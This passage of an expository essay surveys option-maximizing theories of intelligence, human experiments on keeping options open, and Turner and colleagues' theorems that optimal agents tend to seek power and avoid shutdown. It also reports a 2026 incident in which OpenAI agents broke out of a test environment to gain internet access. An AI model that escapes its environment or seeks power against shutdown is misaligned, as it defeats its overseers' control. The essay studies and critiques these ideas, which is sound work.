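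Other scientists were mostly curious. Monroe quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the paper an "intriguing new insight into the physics of intelligence". Tegmark wasn't involved in the research, but Wissner-Gross and Freer thank him for helpful discussions. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute told Inside Science that the paper was provocative and an honest attempt at big questions, and suggested looking for the same behavior in Wikipedia. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, wanted to understand the mechanism better and had some reservations, which he thought might come from differences in jargon. Canessa, who claims priority, called the paper's claim about the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

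Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that, unlike essentially all other AI, Entropica needed no explicit goal. A commenter in the online discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected that much of the intelligence lies in choosing which quantity to maximize. The commenter added that one could run the disk simulation first, see where the disks ended up, and only then label them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. This seems right. "Maximize path entropy" is as much an objective as "balance the pole", although it is more general and requires less knowledge of the task.

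### What Go programs maximize

Go supports the theory better than cosmology does, because Go programs sample possible futures. But this doesn't show that the sampling serves to keep the largest number of game states within reach, which is what the 2013 paper and Ball's first account suggest.

The leading Go programs of that period used *Monte Carlo tree search*. From the current position, the program plays out many games to the end, partly at random, and records who wins. It then concentrates on the moves that have done well. A common rule for choosing which move to try next is to pick the one with the highest value of

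w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulated games that began with the move, w is how many of them the program won, N is the total number of simulated games, and c sets how much the program explores. The first term is the estimated chance of winning. The second is larger for moves that the program has rarely tried.

Suppose move A leaves 1,000 equally likely continuations, of which 400 are wins, while move B leaves 10, of which 9 are wins. Path entropy is about 10 bits after A and 3.3 bits after B, so an agent that maximized path entropy would choose A. A Go program would choose B, because B leads to a win 90 percent of the time and A only 40 percent. The second term in the formula makes the program try a variety of moves, but only in its simulations, where variety improves the estimates. The term does not favor positions with more continuations.

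Wissner-Gross gave the more accurate description in an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, where he said that the best programs choose the move that preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins". That fraction can rise while the number of futures falls, as with move B. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also used a neural network trained to predict the winner.

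Options still matter in board games, because a player with few moves is often in trouble. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats options as a means of maximizing utility, which an AI system can get better at by maximizing its future options. The book's example is an Othello program from 1980 that learned how important each feature of a position was. A program that learns this way can give mobility a low weight if mobility doesn't help it win.

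### Checkmate, proofs and promises

If a chess game is the agent's whole world, checkmate is an absorbing state. An agent that maximized path entropy might defend quite well, because it would avoid being checkmated, but it would also avoid checkmating its opponent. Even with a queen and two rooks against a bare king, it would keep making harmless moves until the rules ended the game.

Mathematics is an even harder case for the theory. A proof needs only one valid path from the assumptions to the conclusion. Having many possible lines of argument helps during the search, but being able to derive more statements is not always better. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent that wanted to be able to derive as many statements as possible should assume a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

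Promises work by removing options. If Ann promises to lend Ben her car on Saturday, Ben can make plans because Ann has ruled out using it herself. A promise that left all her options open would be useless to him. Ann may gain options later, since people who keep their word get more help from others. But this later gain doesn't explain why someone would keep a promise to a dying friend when nobody else would know if they broke it.

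### Can a longer horizon explain every sacrifice?

Wissner-Gross has a general reply to such cases. In his talk, he compared pursuing a goal to going through a tunnel, which restricts a traveler for a while but leads to many other places. Similarly, an investor ties up money now to have more later, and a chess player tries to win for what winning brings outside the game.

The reply works in some cases, and we can calculate which ones. Suppose an agent is in a room with four choices at every step, worth 2 bits per step. A five-step corridor with no choices leads to another room with eight choices at every step, worth 3 bits per step. Over a horizon of T steps, staying is worth 2T bits and leaving is worth 3(T − 5) bits. These are equal when T is 15, so the agent gains by leaving only if its horizon is longer than 15 steps.

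Someone could fit the theory to either outcome by choosing the horizon after seeing what the agent did, picking a short horizon if it stayed and a long one if it left. Wissner-Gross and Freer's condition for interesting behavior does not prevent this, because it sets only a minimum horizon.

Some sacrifices do not increase a person's own options over any time horizon. A dying woman who spends her last week putting her affairs in order for her children will have no later options of her own. A defender of the theory could count her children's options instead, but this changes whose futures matter. If defenders could also freely change the horizon and the list of options, they could describe almost any choice as keeping options open, and the theory would be unfalsifiable.

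The equation is falsifiable once researchers fix its inputs, such as the time horizon, in advance. For example, an agent with a horizon of 15 steps should enter a corridor shorter than five steps and refuse a longer one that leads to the same room. Researchers could estimate the horizon from one set of choices and use it to predict another. The 2013 simulations did not attempt this, but experiments on whether people pay to keep options open come closer.

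### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

A well-known alternative scores results instead of options. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describe intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, which they set out at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

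Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

For example, if there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment and all of it in the complex one scores 0.094. An agent that earns all the reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 0.125. With equal weights, the first agent would score 50% higher than the second.

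Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify favoring simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects this justification. Their measure of intelligence also has a practical problem, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment.

An agent that only maximized path entropy would have a serious weakness on this measure. Suppose there are two copies of the same building. In one, the agent earns rewards for going into a closet and staying there, and in the other it earns them for walking around. If the rewards do not affect where the agent can go, path entropy is the same in both buildings, so the agent behaves the same way in both. It would do well in one and badly in the other, however far ahead it looked. An agent that learned from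 the rewards could do well in both.

Universal intelligence gets this flexibility by leaving the source of goals unexplained, since each environment comes with a reward. Wissner-Gross wants to explain where goals come from, which is more ambitious. But a theory of intelligence also has to explain the ability to pursue goals that someone else sets, including goals that use up options.

### Models, computing costs and relevant variables

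Neither parameter in Wissner-Gross and Freer's equation describes how well the agent understands its world. The equation uses the true probabilities of future paths, which a real agent would have to estimate from a learned model. Learning such a model is a large part of what people call intelligence. A chess grandmaster and a beginner may be equally keen to keep their options open and may look equally far ahead, but the grandmaster knows much better which moves will keep those options open.

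The accuracy of the model plays a central part in a definition from June 2026. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as making rare but valid futures more likely. If such futures have a probability of δ without the system and P with it, the system's score, or *lift*, is

I = (P − δ)/δ

Suppose that random typing produced a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, far more often than it really would. A mathematician who succeeds half the time would have a lift of 499. One who always writes the same valid proof would have a lift of 999, the highest possible for this target, even though the path entropy of her typing is zero.

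Chattopadhyay proves that lift can be no greater than (α − 1)Φ, where α is the largest factor by which the system can raise the probability of a future, and Φ is the share of rare valid futures that its internal model identifies. With α at 500 and Φ at 0.6, the limit is about 299. The theorem assumes that the system does not also raise the probability of the valid futures its model misses, so a large α cannot fully make up for a poor model. Lift also depends on which futures someone chooses to count as valid. Either keeping a pole upright or keeping it whirling could earn a high lift, depending on that choice.

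Simulating futures can also take a lot of computation. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten chess moves. A computer that examined a billion per second would need almost a week to check them all. Random sampling is faster, but if only one sequence wins, a million samples have about one chance in 590 million of including it.

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to put resource limits into a definition of intelligence, because performance is all that matters to them. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, puts the cost of thinking directly into the score:

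χ = W/I

Here W is the goal-directed work that an agent accomplishes, and I is the information it irreversibly processes, for example by erasing its memory. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit known as Landauer's principle. If two agents do the same goal-directed work and one irreversibly processes twice as much information, it is half as intelligent by this measure. A program that simulated a million futures and erased the results would need to use them to accomplish enough extra work to offset the information it erased.

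Finally, the choice of variables matters as much here as the list of actions did for the occupancy agents. Suppose a description of a chess game includes the exact position of each piece within its square. Nudging the pieces then creates far more possible paths than playing does, so an agent that maximized path entropy might nudge pieces instead of playing. Fagan proposes choosing the boundary of the agent and the variables that describe it to get the most useful work from the least information. This would rule out the nudges, but only because a goal already determines which work is useful.

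*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure with limited energy, time and memory. A large random table contains many states, but it is not intelligent unless its structure helps a system do something useful, such as track regularities, choose better actions, recover from disturbances or "preserve viable futures". On this definition, keeping options open is one of several uses of intelligence, and the only options that count are futures in which the system can still function.

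## Do people keep their options open?

If people value open futures for their own sake, they should be willing to give something up to keep them. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game. Each player had 100 clicks to use in three rooms. Clicking inside a room paid a few cents, drawn at random from that room's payoffs. Clicking on a door moved the player to another room but paid nothing. For some players, all three doors stayed open. For others, every click shrank the doors of the other two rooms by a fifteenth of their full width. A door the player ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good, but one click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

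The first experiment had 157 players, recruited around a university campus. Every room paid 3 cents a click on average, so the most profitable plan was to pick one and stay there. Players switched rooms an average of 7.5 times when the doors could not vanish and 16.7 times when they could. The extra switches cost each player about 28 cents out of a possible total of about 3 dollars. Moving to the next room in rotation every seven clicks, for a total of about 14 switches, would have kept all three doors open to the end.

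These players had to discover the payoffs, so some of their switching may have been a sensible search for a better room. In a second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks, some players had a practice round and others learned beforehand that the three rooms had the same average payoff. The threat of losing a door still increased switching by a similar amount. Players whose doors could vanish gave up on their least favorite room after 27 clicks on average, compared with 10 for the others.

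In a third experiment, some of the 86 participants paid 3 cents for each switch, and the threat again increased switching. The paper describes this fee as doubling the cost of a switch, but the payoffs it lists for this experiment average 10 cents a click, so the fee would have raised the cost by only 30 percent.

### Flexibility or fear of loss?

Shin and Ariely then tested whether players wanted flexibility or just disliked losing things. In a fourth experiment, with 91 people, some players could bring back a vanished door by pressing a button.

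| What happens to a neglected door | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| It never vanishes | 6.1 |
| It vanishes, but the player can restore it for free | 10.4 |
| It vanishes, and restoring it costs 6 cents | 13.0 |
| It vanishes, and restoring it costs 30 cents | 12.1 |
| It vanishes for good | 12.8 |

A player who can restore a door for free has the same options as one whose doors never vanish. Path entropy and empowerment therefore give no reason to switch more when doors vanish, but players did. Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss was the stronger motive. Their results seem to support this, but each condition had only about 20 people. The gap between 10.4 and 12.8 was not statistically significant, and a larger experiment might show that flexibility matters too.

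A taste for variety alone would also produce far more switching than this. At each click, a player can stay in the current room or go to either of the other two. An agent that ignored the money and maximized the variety of its actions would choose each option about a third of the time, so it would switch rooms about 67 times in 100 clicks.

Shin and Ariely found the basic effect in all four experiments and in a further run with 35 people. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, adapted the game to study how variability affects the effort people make to keep options. The case for loss aversion still depends mostly on one small comparison with a condition where people could restore lost options for free.

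### Empowerment in Little Alchemy 2

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied people playing the online game Little Alchemy 2 for fun. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. For example, fire and earth make lava. Every element a player makes stays available. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The data cover 29,493 players and 4.7 million attempts.

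Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". Because players don't know the recipes, the researchers had to estimate what a player might reasonably guess. They turned each element's name into 300 numbers that capture how people use the word in Wikipedia articles. One neural network used these numbers to predict whether a combination would work, and another predicted what it would make. Both networks learned from part of the recipe list, and the researchers used only their predictions for combinations outside that part. The estimate for a combination is

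E = P(success) × Σ P(element) × n(element)

where n is the number of further elements that the first network expects an element to produce. Suppose a combination has a 50 percent chance of working, and a working combination gives "human" with probability 0.6 and "alien" with probability 0.4. Using the true counts for n, its score is 0.5 × (0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 1), or about 25.

This measure counts expected products rather than computing a channel capacity. It also includes combinations with elements the player has not made yet, so it reflects an element's potential more than the player's current control.

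The researchers tested the score by comparing each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. They also gave each element an uncertainty score that was higher the less the player had used it, much like the exploration term in Go programs. A model with both scores fitted best, with coefficients of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, but accounting for this hardly changed the result for empowerment.

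A simpler explanation is that players wanted their combinations to work. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. This analysis used the game's true recipes, so the figure is not strictly comparable with 0.38. It is still clearly above zero, but suggests that much of the apparent preference for empowerment is a preference for success. Players' decisions to stop playing are better evidence that they valued empowerment. They were more likely to continue after making empowering elements, while success in itself made them slightly more likely to quit.

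Brändle and colleagues repeated the main result in a smaller version of the game with 97 paid players. Another 98 people played with the same recipes but scrambled pictures and nonsense names, and empowerment no longer predicted their choices. These players may have wanted empowering elements just as much, but they could not recognize them. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* uses the game to compare adults with children, who in earlier research had seemed more inclined to seek uncertainty.

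The study doesn't show that players valued options for their own sake. The paid players earned 10 cents for each new element, so an element that led to many others was worth more money. An unpaid player who wanted to complete the collection would have had a similar reason to choose it.

It also separates empowerment from path entropy only over a short horizon. With 10 elements there are 55 possible combinations, counting an element combined with itself. An eleventh element raises the number to 66, whether it is "human" or "alien", so a player who cared only about the variety of the next attempt would value the two equally. Over a longer horizon, both theories favor "human" because it leads to more elements and so to more possible attempts.

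### Groups on a shared board

Boos, Hornischer and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling of human group coordination*, applied the idea to groups of people. Players moved around a virtual board of hexagonal cells and could see one another's positions. They earned money for reaching certain cells, and more if several players reached the same one. The researchers compared the players' behavior with two kinds of simulated agent. One kind moved to maximize its future movement options, much like the agents in Hornischer's earlier simulations, and the other used reinforcement learning to maximize its payoff. The option-maximizing agents matched the players' behavior more closely.

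This is some of the most direct evidence that option-counting can describe human groups, but it is weak evidence about their motives. The payoffs gave people a good reason to stay together, whatever they thought of their options. The learning agents also earned less than the people did, so they may have matched the people poorly because their learning method was weak, not because reward-seeking is a bad explanation.

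In *Foresight AND Hindsight*, Nadin (2021) comments on a paper in which Hornischer and others connect future state maximization with von Foerster's rule. He argues that neither the paper nor a 2019 workshop talk by Boos and Hornischer shows that the principle is characteristic of intelligence.

### Closing doors on purpose

Shin and Ariely ended by asking when people would want to eliminate options. Economists have found several such cases. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 percent accepted. In *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Frank Schilbach studied cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. About a third of those offered the choice preferred a payment that was higher if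 they arrived sober to a fixed payment, even though the fixed payment was more than they could get by arriving sober.

Savings and sobriety may give people more options later, but that defense of option-keeping works less well for the laboratory experiment in Séverine Toussaert's *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018). Participants had a tedious task to do and could be tempted to read a story. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available, even though they expected to resist it, and nearly all of those who then faced the temptation did resist. Empowerment counts an option even if the agent never uses it, so removing the story should have been a loss. The occupancy principle fits this result better, because it values only the variety that an agent's own behavior will contain.

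Evidence that people prefer smaller menus is less consistent. In a supermarket experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set out either 24 jams or 6 for shoppers to taste. More people stopped at the large display, but only 3 percent of them bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the small one. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was close to zero, although results varied widely. Large menus may put people off when the options are hard to compare, but there is no general preference for fewer.

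People have chosen to bind themselves in many settings, but the share who do may overstate how many want to. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members some contracts that rewarded them only if they went often enough, and others only if they didn't go too often. People who accepted one kind were more likely to accept the other, which suggests that some were confused or just being agreeable.

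### Behavior without an outside reward

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that reward maximization doesn't explain the variety of natural behavior. An animal that maximized a fixed reward would, after enough learning, need only one best action in each state, but real animals keep varying what they do. Newborn babies move their limbs with no clear purpose, rats explore mazes when they could stay in a cage with free food, and zebrafish keep swimming even when every place is equally rewarding.

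Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose explaining this variety with a single permanent objective, the variety of future actions and states. Drives such as thirst arise temporarily to serve that objective, and goals such as walking to a particular well serve the drives. They argue against adding more rewards instead, such as one for food and another for play, because something would then have to decide which reward matters at a given moment, and something else would have to guide that decision, without end.

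The argument shows that one objective could organize many drives, but it doesn't show that the objective must be variety. Survival would also end the regress, as the authors note. And a fixed reward doesn't always lead to monotonous behavior. If an animal's state includes its hunger, thirst and tiredness, its day can be varied even if it always takes the single best action for its state.

The review reports no new experiment on animals or people. Its most specific suggestion is that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that researchers usually associate with reward, may signal how unlikely an action is, as the occupancy principle's bonus would require. In mice exploring an open arena without any reward, bursts of dopamine made the movement they accompanied more likely to recur, and the movements that followed became more varied. But Moreno-Bote and colleagues also describe the bursts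 as coinciding with movements at random. A better test would be whether the bursts are larger for rarer movements, as they should be if dopamine signals rarity.

They also suggest that surprising changes in the animal's state could raise or lower dopamine, depending on how close the animal is to a reward. This prediction would be hard to refute unless researchers specify the direction in advance.

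### Telling the motives apart

Many of these findings fit several theories. A rat that leaves free food to explore a maze could be seeking variety, control or knowledge. The review also cites more informative experiments, in which monkeys give up some of their juice to learn early how much juice is coming, even though knowing cannot change the amount.

In a common version, the monkey chooses between a cue that reveals the reward and a random cue that reveals nothing. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards and two equally likely cues of each kind. Choosing the informative cue produces 1 bit of entropy, because the cue determines which reward follows, while choosing the random cue produces 2 bits, one from the cue and one from the reward. An agent that maximized path entropy, including the part due to chance, would therefore choose the random cue. The occupancy agents in the world that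 Viteri and colleagues constructed likewise usually passed up the informative action. Empowerment gives no reason to prefer either cue, because the monkey controls neither the cues nor the reward. Monkeys choose the informative cue, as curiosity predicts.

| Finding | Path entropy | Empowerment | Curiosity | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep doors open when all rooms pay the same on average | Fits | Fits | Fits weakly | Does not fit |
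| They also do so when they can restore doors for free | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Alchemy players choose elements that lead to many others | Fits with a long horizon | Fits | Fits | Fits if they want a full collection |
| Monkeys pay for information they cannot use | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Some people remove a temptation they would resist | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits if resisting is unpleasant |

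None of these experiments favors path entropy over all three of its rivals. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe telling the theories apart as an open problem, and suggest building experiments around extreme cases, such as a television that shows only noise. An experiment could, for instance, let people choose between a reliable and a scrambled room like those described earlier. Someone maximizing empowerment would prefer the reliable room, while someone maximizing path entropy would prefer the scrambled one. Someone driven by curiosity might try both, but should lose interest in each after learning how it works.

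## Do more future paths mean more power?

An agent can have many possible futures and still be unable to get what it wants. The eight near-identical storerooms described earlier offer more futures than the kitchen and the street but are less use to a hungry visitor. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, therefore measure what an agent could achieve. (Their lead author, Alexander Turner, is not the Turner of the flocking papers.)

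They treat a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a reward. Their measure, POWER, averages the best result an agent could get over a probability distribution of such goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × ⟨V\*(s) − R(s)⟩

V\*(s) is the highest discounted total reward available from state s, γ is the discount factor, and the brackets denote an average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

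Suppose an agent enters a building, ends up in one room and stays there forever. Each room's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so choosing between two rooms gives a POWER of 2/3.

| What the agent finds | Path entropy | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, to a kitchen and a street | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |
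| Eight doors, to rooms with independent rewards | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Eight doors, to storerooms that share one reward | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.50 |
| Eight corridors, all to the same room | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Eight doors, one of which the wind opens | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Empowerment here concerns the final room, and the discount factor is close to 1. All the eight-branch buildings have the same path entropy, but three of them give the agent less POWER than two ordinary doors do. Empowerment reflects the problem with the corridors and the wind but not the one with the storerooms, because its definition includes no goals.

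The discount factor matters for the corridors because each corridor is also a state with its own reward. For discount factors below 4/7, the eight corridors give more POWER than the two doors.

Turner and colleagues also fault empowerment for depending on an arbitrary horizon and ignoring what happens along the way. Suppose an agent chooses one of two jobs and then one of two cities. If each job is available only in its own city, there are two paths, and if both jobs are available in both cities, there are four. Empowerment over the final city is 1 bit either way. Path entropy rises from 1 bit to 2, and POWER rises from 0.62 to 0.67 with a discount factor of 0.5. Path entropy is the better guide here because the agent can choose any of the paths and might want any of them.

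### What the theorem counts

Turner and colleagues then prove that, in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent must choose between actions a and b. Each action has a set of patterns of later visits to states that the agent's policies could produce. The theorem requires a's set to contain a copy of b's, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in b's set into one in a's. The agent must also have no other way into the regions that a and b lead to.

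Under these conditions, for any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favor a over b as favor b over a. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with the video game Pac-Man. Going left leads to a deadly ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The ghost has the highest reward in two of them, and a fruit has it in the other four.

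Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so the 2019 paper proves a version for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. This version compares only the cycles of states in which an agent could end up. Such agents tend to end up in the larger set of cycles, so they tend not to remain in any particular state, including shutdown.

An action that is optimal for most goals doesn't always lead to the state with the most POWER. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but it is optimal with probability only 1/3, because going to that state is a detour for most goals. POWER depends on how much an agent can gain on average, while the theorem is about how often an action is best.

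### Does it predict what trained systems will do?

The count leaves out how rewards are distributed among the rooms. Of the ten rooms, the eight storerooms share one reward, while the kitchen and the street each have their own. There are 45 ways to choose which two rooms have their own rewards. In 28 of them, both rooms are behind the eight doors, and the eight doors give more POWER. In 16, there is one on each side, and POWER is equal. In the last, which matches the actual building, the two doors give more POWER. The theorem is correct about the 45 arrangements but can't be used to determine which of them is real.

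Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rearrangements are not equally likely. They add that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their own results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues this point with an example about character. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime without making crime any more likely. Similarly, we can learn little from counting reward functions about an agent whose training gave it some ability to learn values.

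Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. If this is true, the danger has an easy fix. The alternative is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike, but then counting states was never a reliable guide to what such an agent would do.

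Another objection is that POWER is compatible with almost any purpose. An agent that wants to save whales also benefits from being able to achieve more. Thorstad argues that the theorem therefore doesn't show agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

Turner and Tadepalli wrote their paper partly in reply to the objection that trained systems are not optimal. They show that a decision procedure need not be optimal, only *retargetable*. Suppose that whenever a setting leads the procedure to choose outcome A, n different rearrangements of that setting would lead it to choose B. If rearrangements of different settings never coincide, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. This result covers some procedures that are far from optimal, but not one that always does the same thing. It does not show that training is equally likely to produce every setting. They also concede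 in a footnote that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent is trying to do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defense that doesn't depend on rewards at each step. The paper models an agent that makes a series of choices leading to a final outcome, and represents ignorance of its goals with a random utility function that favors no outcome in advance. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this may predict little, because options often can't be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals. The two doors and the eight storerooms are an example. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because being able to do almost anything serves almost every goal.

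Evidence about trained systems has to come from observing them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the incident, said the agents had worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. This shows that trained agents sometimes seek general capabilities. It doesn't show how common this is across different kinds of training, which the theorem can't show either.

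### Preserving options without collecting them

Some AI safety researchers use options as a limit on what an agent may do. They give the agent an ordinary task and subtract a penalty from its reward if its actions change what is possible. The penalty is meant to prevent side effects, such as breaking a vase that stands in the agent's way.

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the agent's situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. For each state that is harder to reach than in the baseline, it adds a penalty equal to the reachability lost. States that are easier to reach don't affect the penalty.

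*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, uses a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the sizes of these differences, so the agent is penalized as much for gaining ability as for losing it.

Suppose a robot can reach four of a building's eight rooms. Let its auxiliary goals be to stand in each of the eight rooms, with a value of 1 for a room it can reach and 0 for one it can't. Averaged over the rooms and ignoring travel time, the penalties are:

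| Action | Rooms within reach afterward | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty | Highest path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Take a shortcut that seals off a room | 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.58 bits |
| Pick up a master key | 8 | 0 | 1/2 | 3 bits |

Here path entropy counts one final path to each room. Both penalties discourage the shortcut. Relative reachability neither rewards nor penalizes picking up the master key, and attainable utility preservation discourages it. A path-entropy maximizer would choose the key over anything else in the table. An agent that only preserves options has no reason to acquire more unless its task requires them.

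Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that both penalties measure what the agent itself could still do. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still go anywhere it could before, but the people in the building may not be able to.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to preserve and increase what people can do, so they measure a person's power directly. A goal is a set of states in which something the person might want is true. The person's *capability* for goal g is 1 if g already holds. Otherwise it is

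C_g(s) = γ⟨C_g(s′)⟩

where s′ is the next state and the brackets average over what would happen if the person pursued g. Capability is 0 if the process ends without reaching the goal. It is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. *Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the candidate goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

The form of this equation follows from several requirements. For example, goals out of reach must add nothing, and the power from two unrelated situations must add up. Reliable success must also count for more than a gamble, so ζ must be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which gives 1 bit of power for two goals that a person can certainly reach and 0 bits for four goals with a 50 percent chance each.

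The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best menu size is then about six. If we ignore delay, six options give 1.09 bits of individual power. Twenty give only 0.65 bits, hardly more than the 0.63 bits from two, because the person so often picks the wrong one. Empowerment would keep rising with the number of options, reaching 4.3 bits at twenty.

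The four rooms used earlier to explain empowerment also separate the measures. If every possible outcome is a goal and ζ is 2, the results in bits are:

| Room | Path entropy, including actions | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Paired | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dead end | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 5 | 0 | −3 |

The scrambled room has the highest path entropy but the lowest individual power. A person there has a one-in-eight chance of getting whichever outcome they choose, compared with one in two in the paired room.

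Individual power depends on how the goals are listed. The eight storerooms give 0 bits of power if "be in a storeroom" counts as one goal, and 3 bits if each storeroom is a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham don't have to guess what a particular person wants, but someone still has to decide which differences between states people might care about.

### From individual power to empowerment

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect these measures in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, from November 2026. Their link is *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

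B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

B is a minimum calculated from individual power. Suppose that there are N equally likely goals and no path satisfies more than one. An observer can then guess the person's goal by checking which one the path satisfied. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so the path must contain information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum:

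B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I/N

Here e is the highest possible error rate for the guess, and h(e) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. If e is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, B is zero.

The *directed information* is how much information the person's actual actions convey to the path as it unfolds. Goal revelation can't exceed it because a goal can affect the world only through actions. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version described earlier, measured over the whole path. It is at least as large as the directed information because it takes the maximum over all the ways the person could act, including the way they do act.

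None of the inequalities holds in reverse, as two examples show. In the first, a person has four possible goals and three steps. A robot can either let the person reach the goals or freeze them and turn on a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. The board gives 9 bits of empowerment, because at each of the three steps the person can flip one of the seven switches or none. Letting the person reach the goals gives only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board, even though goal revelation would be zero and every goal would be out of reach.

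In the second example, a person has two goals and attains whichever one they pursue 90 percent of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and B is 0.53 bits. If someone crosses the wires so that pursuing either goal produces the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. An observer who knows about the wiring can infer the goal as well as before, but the person never attains it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a person could take one of eight actions. Each action had randomly drawn chances of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 bits and B 0.27 bits.

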